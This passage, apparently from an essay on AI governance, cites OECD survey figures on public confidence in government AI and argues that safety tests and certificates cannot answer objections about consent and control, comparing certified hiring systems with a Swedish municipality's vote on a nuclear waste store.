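The OECD survey gives some idea of how common such concerns are. People were more confident that government AI would improve services (43%) and cut costs (42%) than that it would treat people fairly (35%), be transparent (34%) or protect personal information (32%). An assessment can at least cover fairness and privacy, but concerns about consent and control need other remedies, such as payment for training data or a local vote on a data centre. A Fairly Trained certificate directly addresses one complaint about consent that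 even an accurate safety test would not.

The OECD figures differ by only about 10 points, which leaves room for doubt. People who trust their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, so some complaints about fairness may express a general distrust of officials. People who knew more about AI were also more optimistic, so some value objections could weaken with experience. But a certifier can't know whether this is true of a particular person, and answering an objection about consent with a test score suggests that nobody listened. People also usually can't refuse a certified hiring system that their employer adopts, whereas the Swedish municipality that accepted a nuclear waste store could have refused it.
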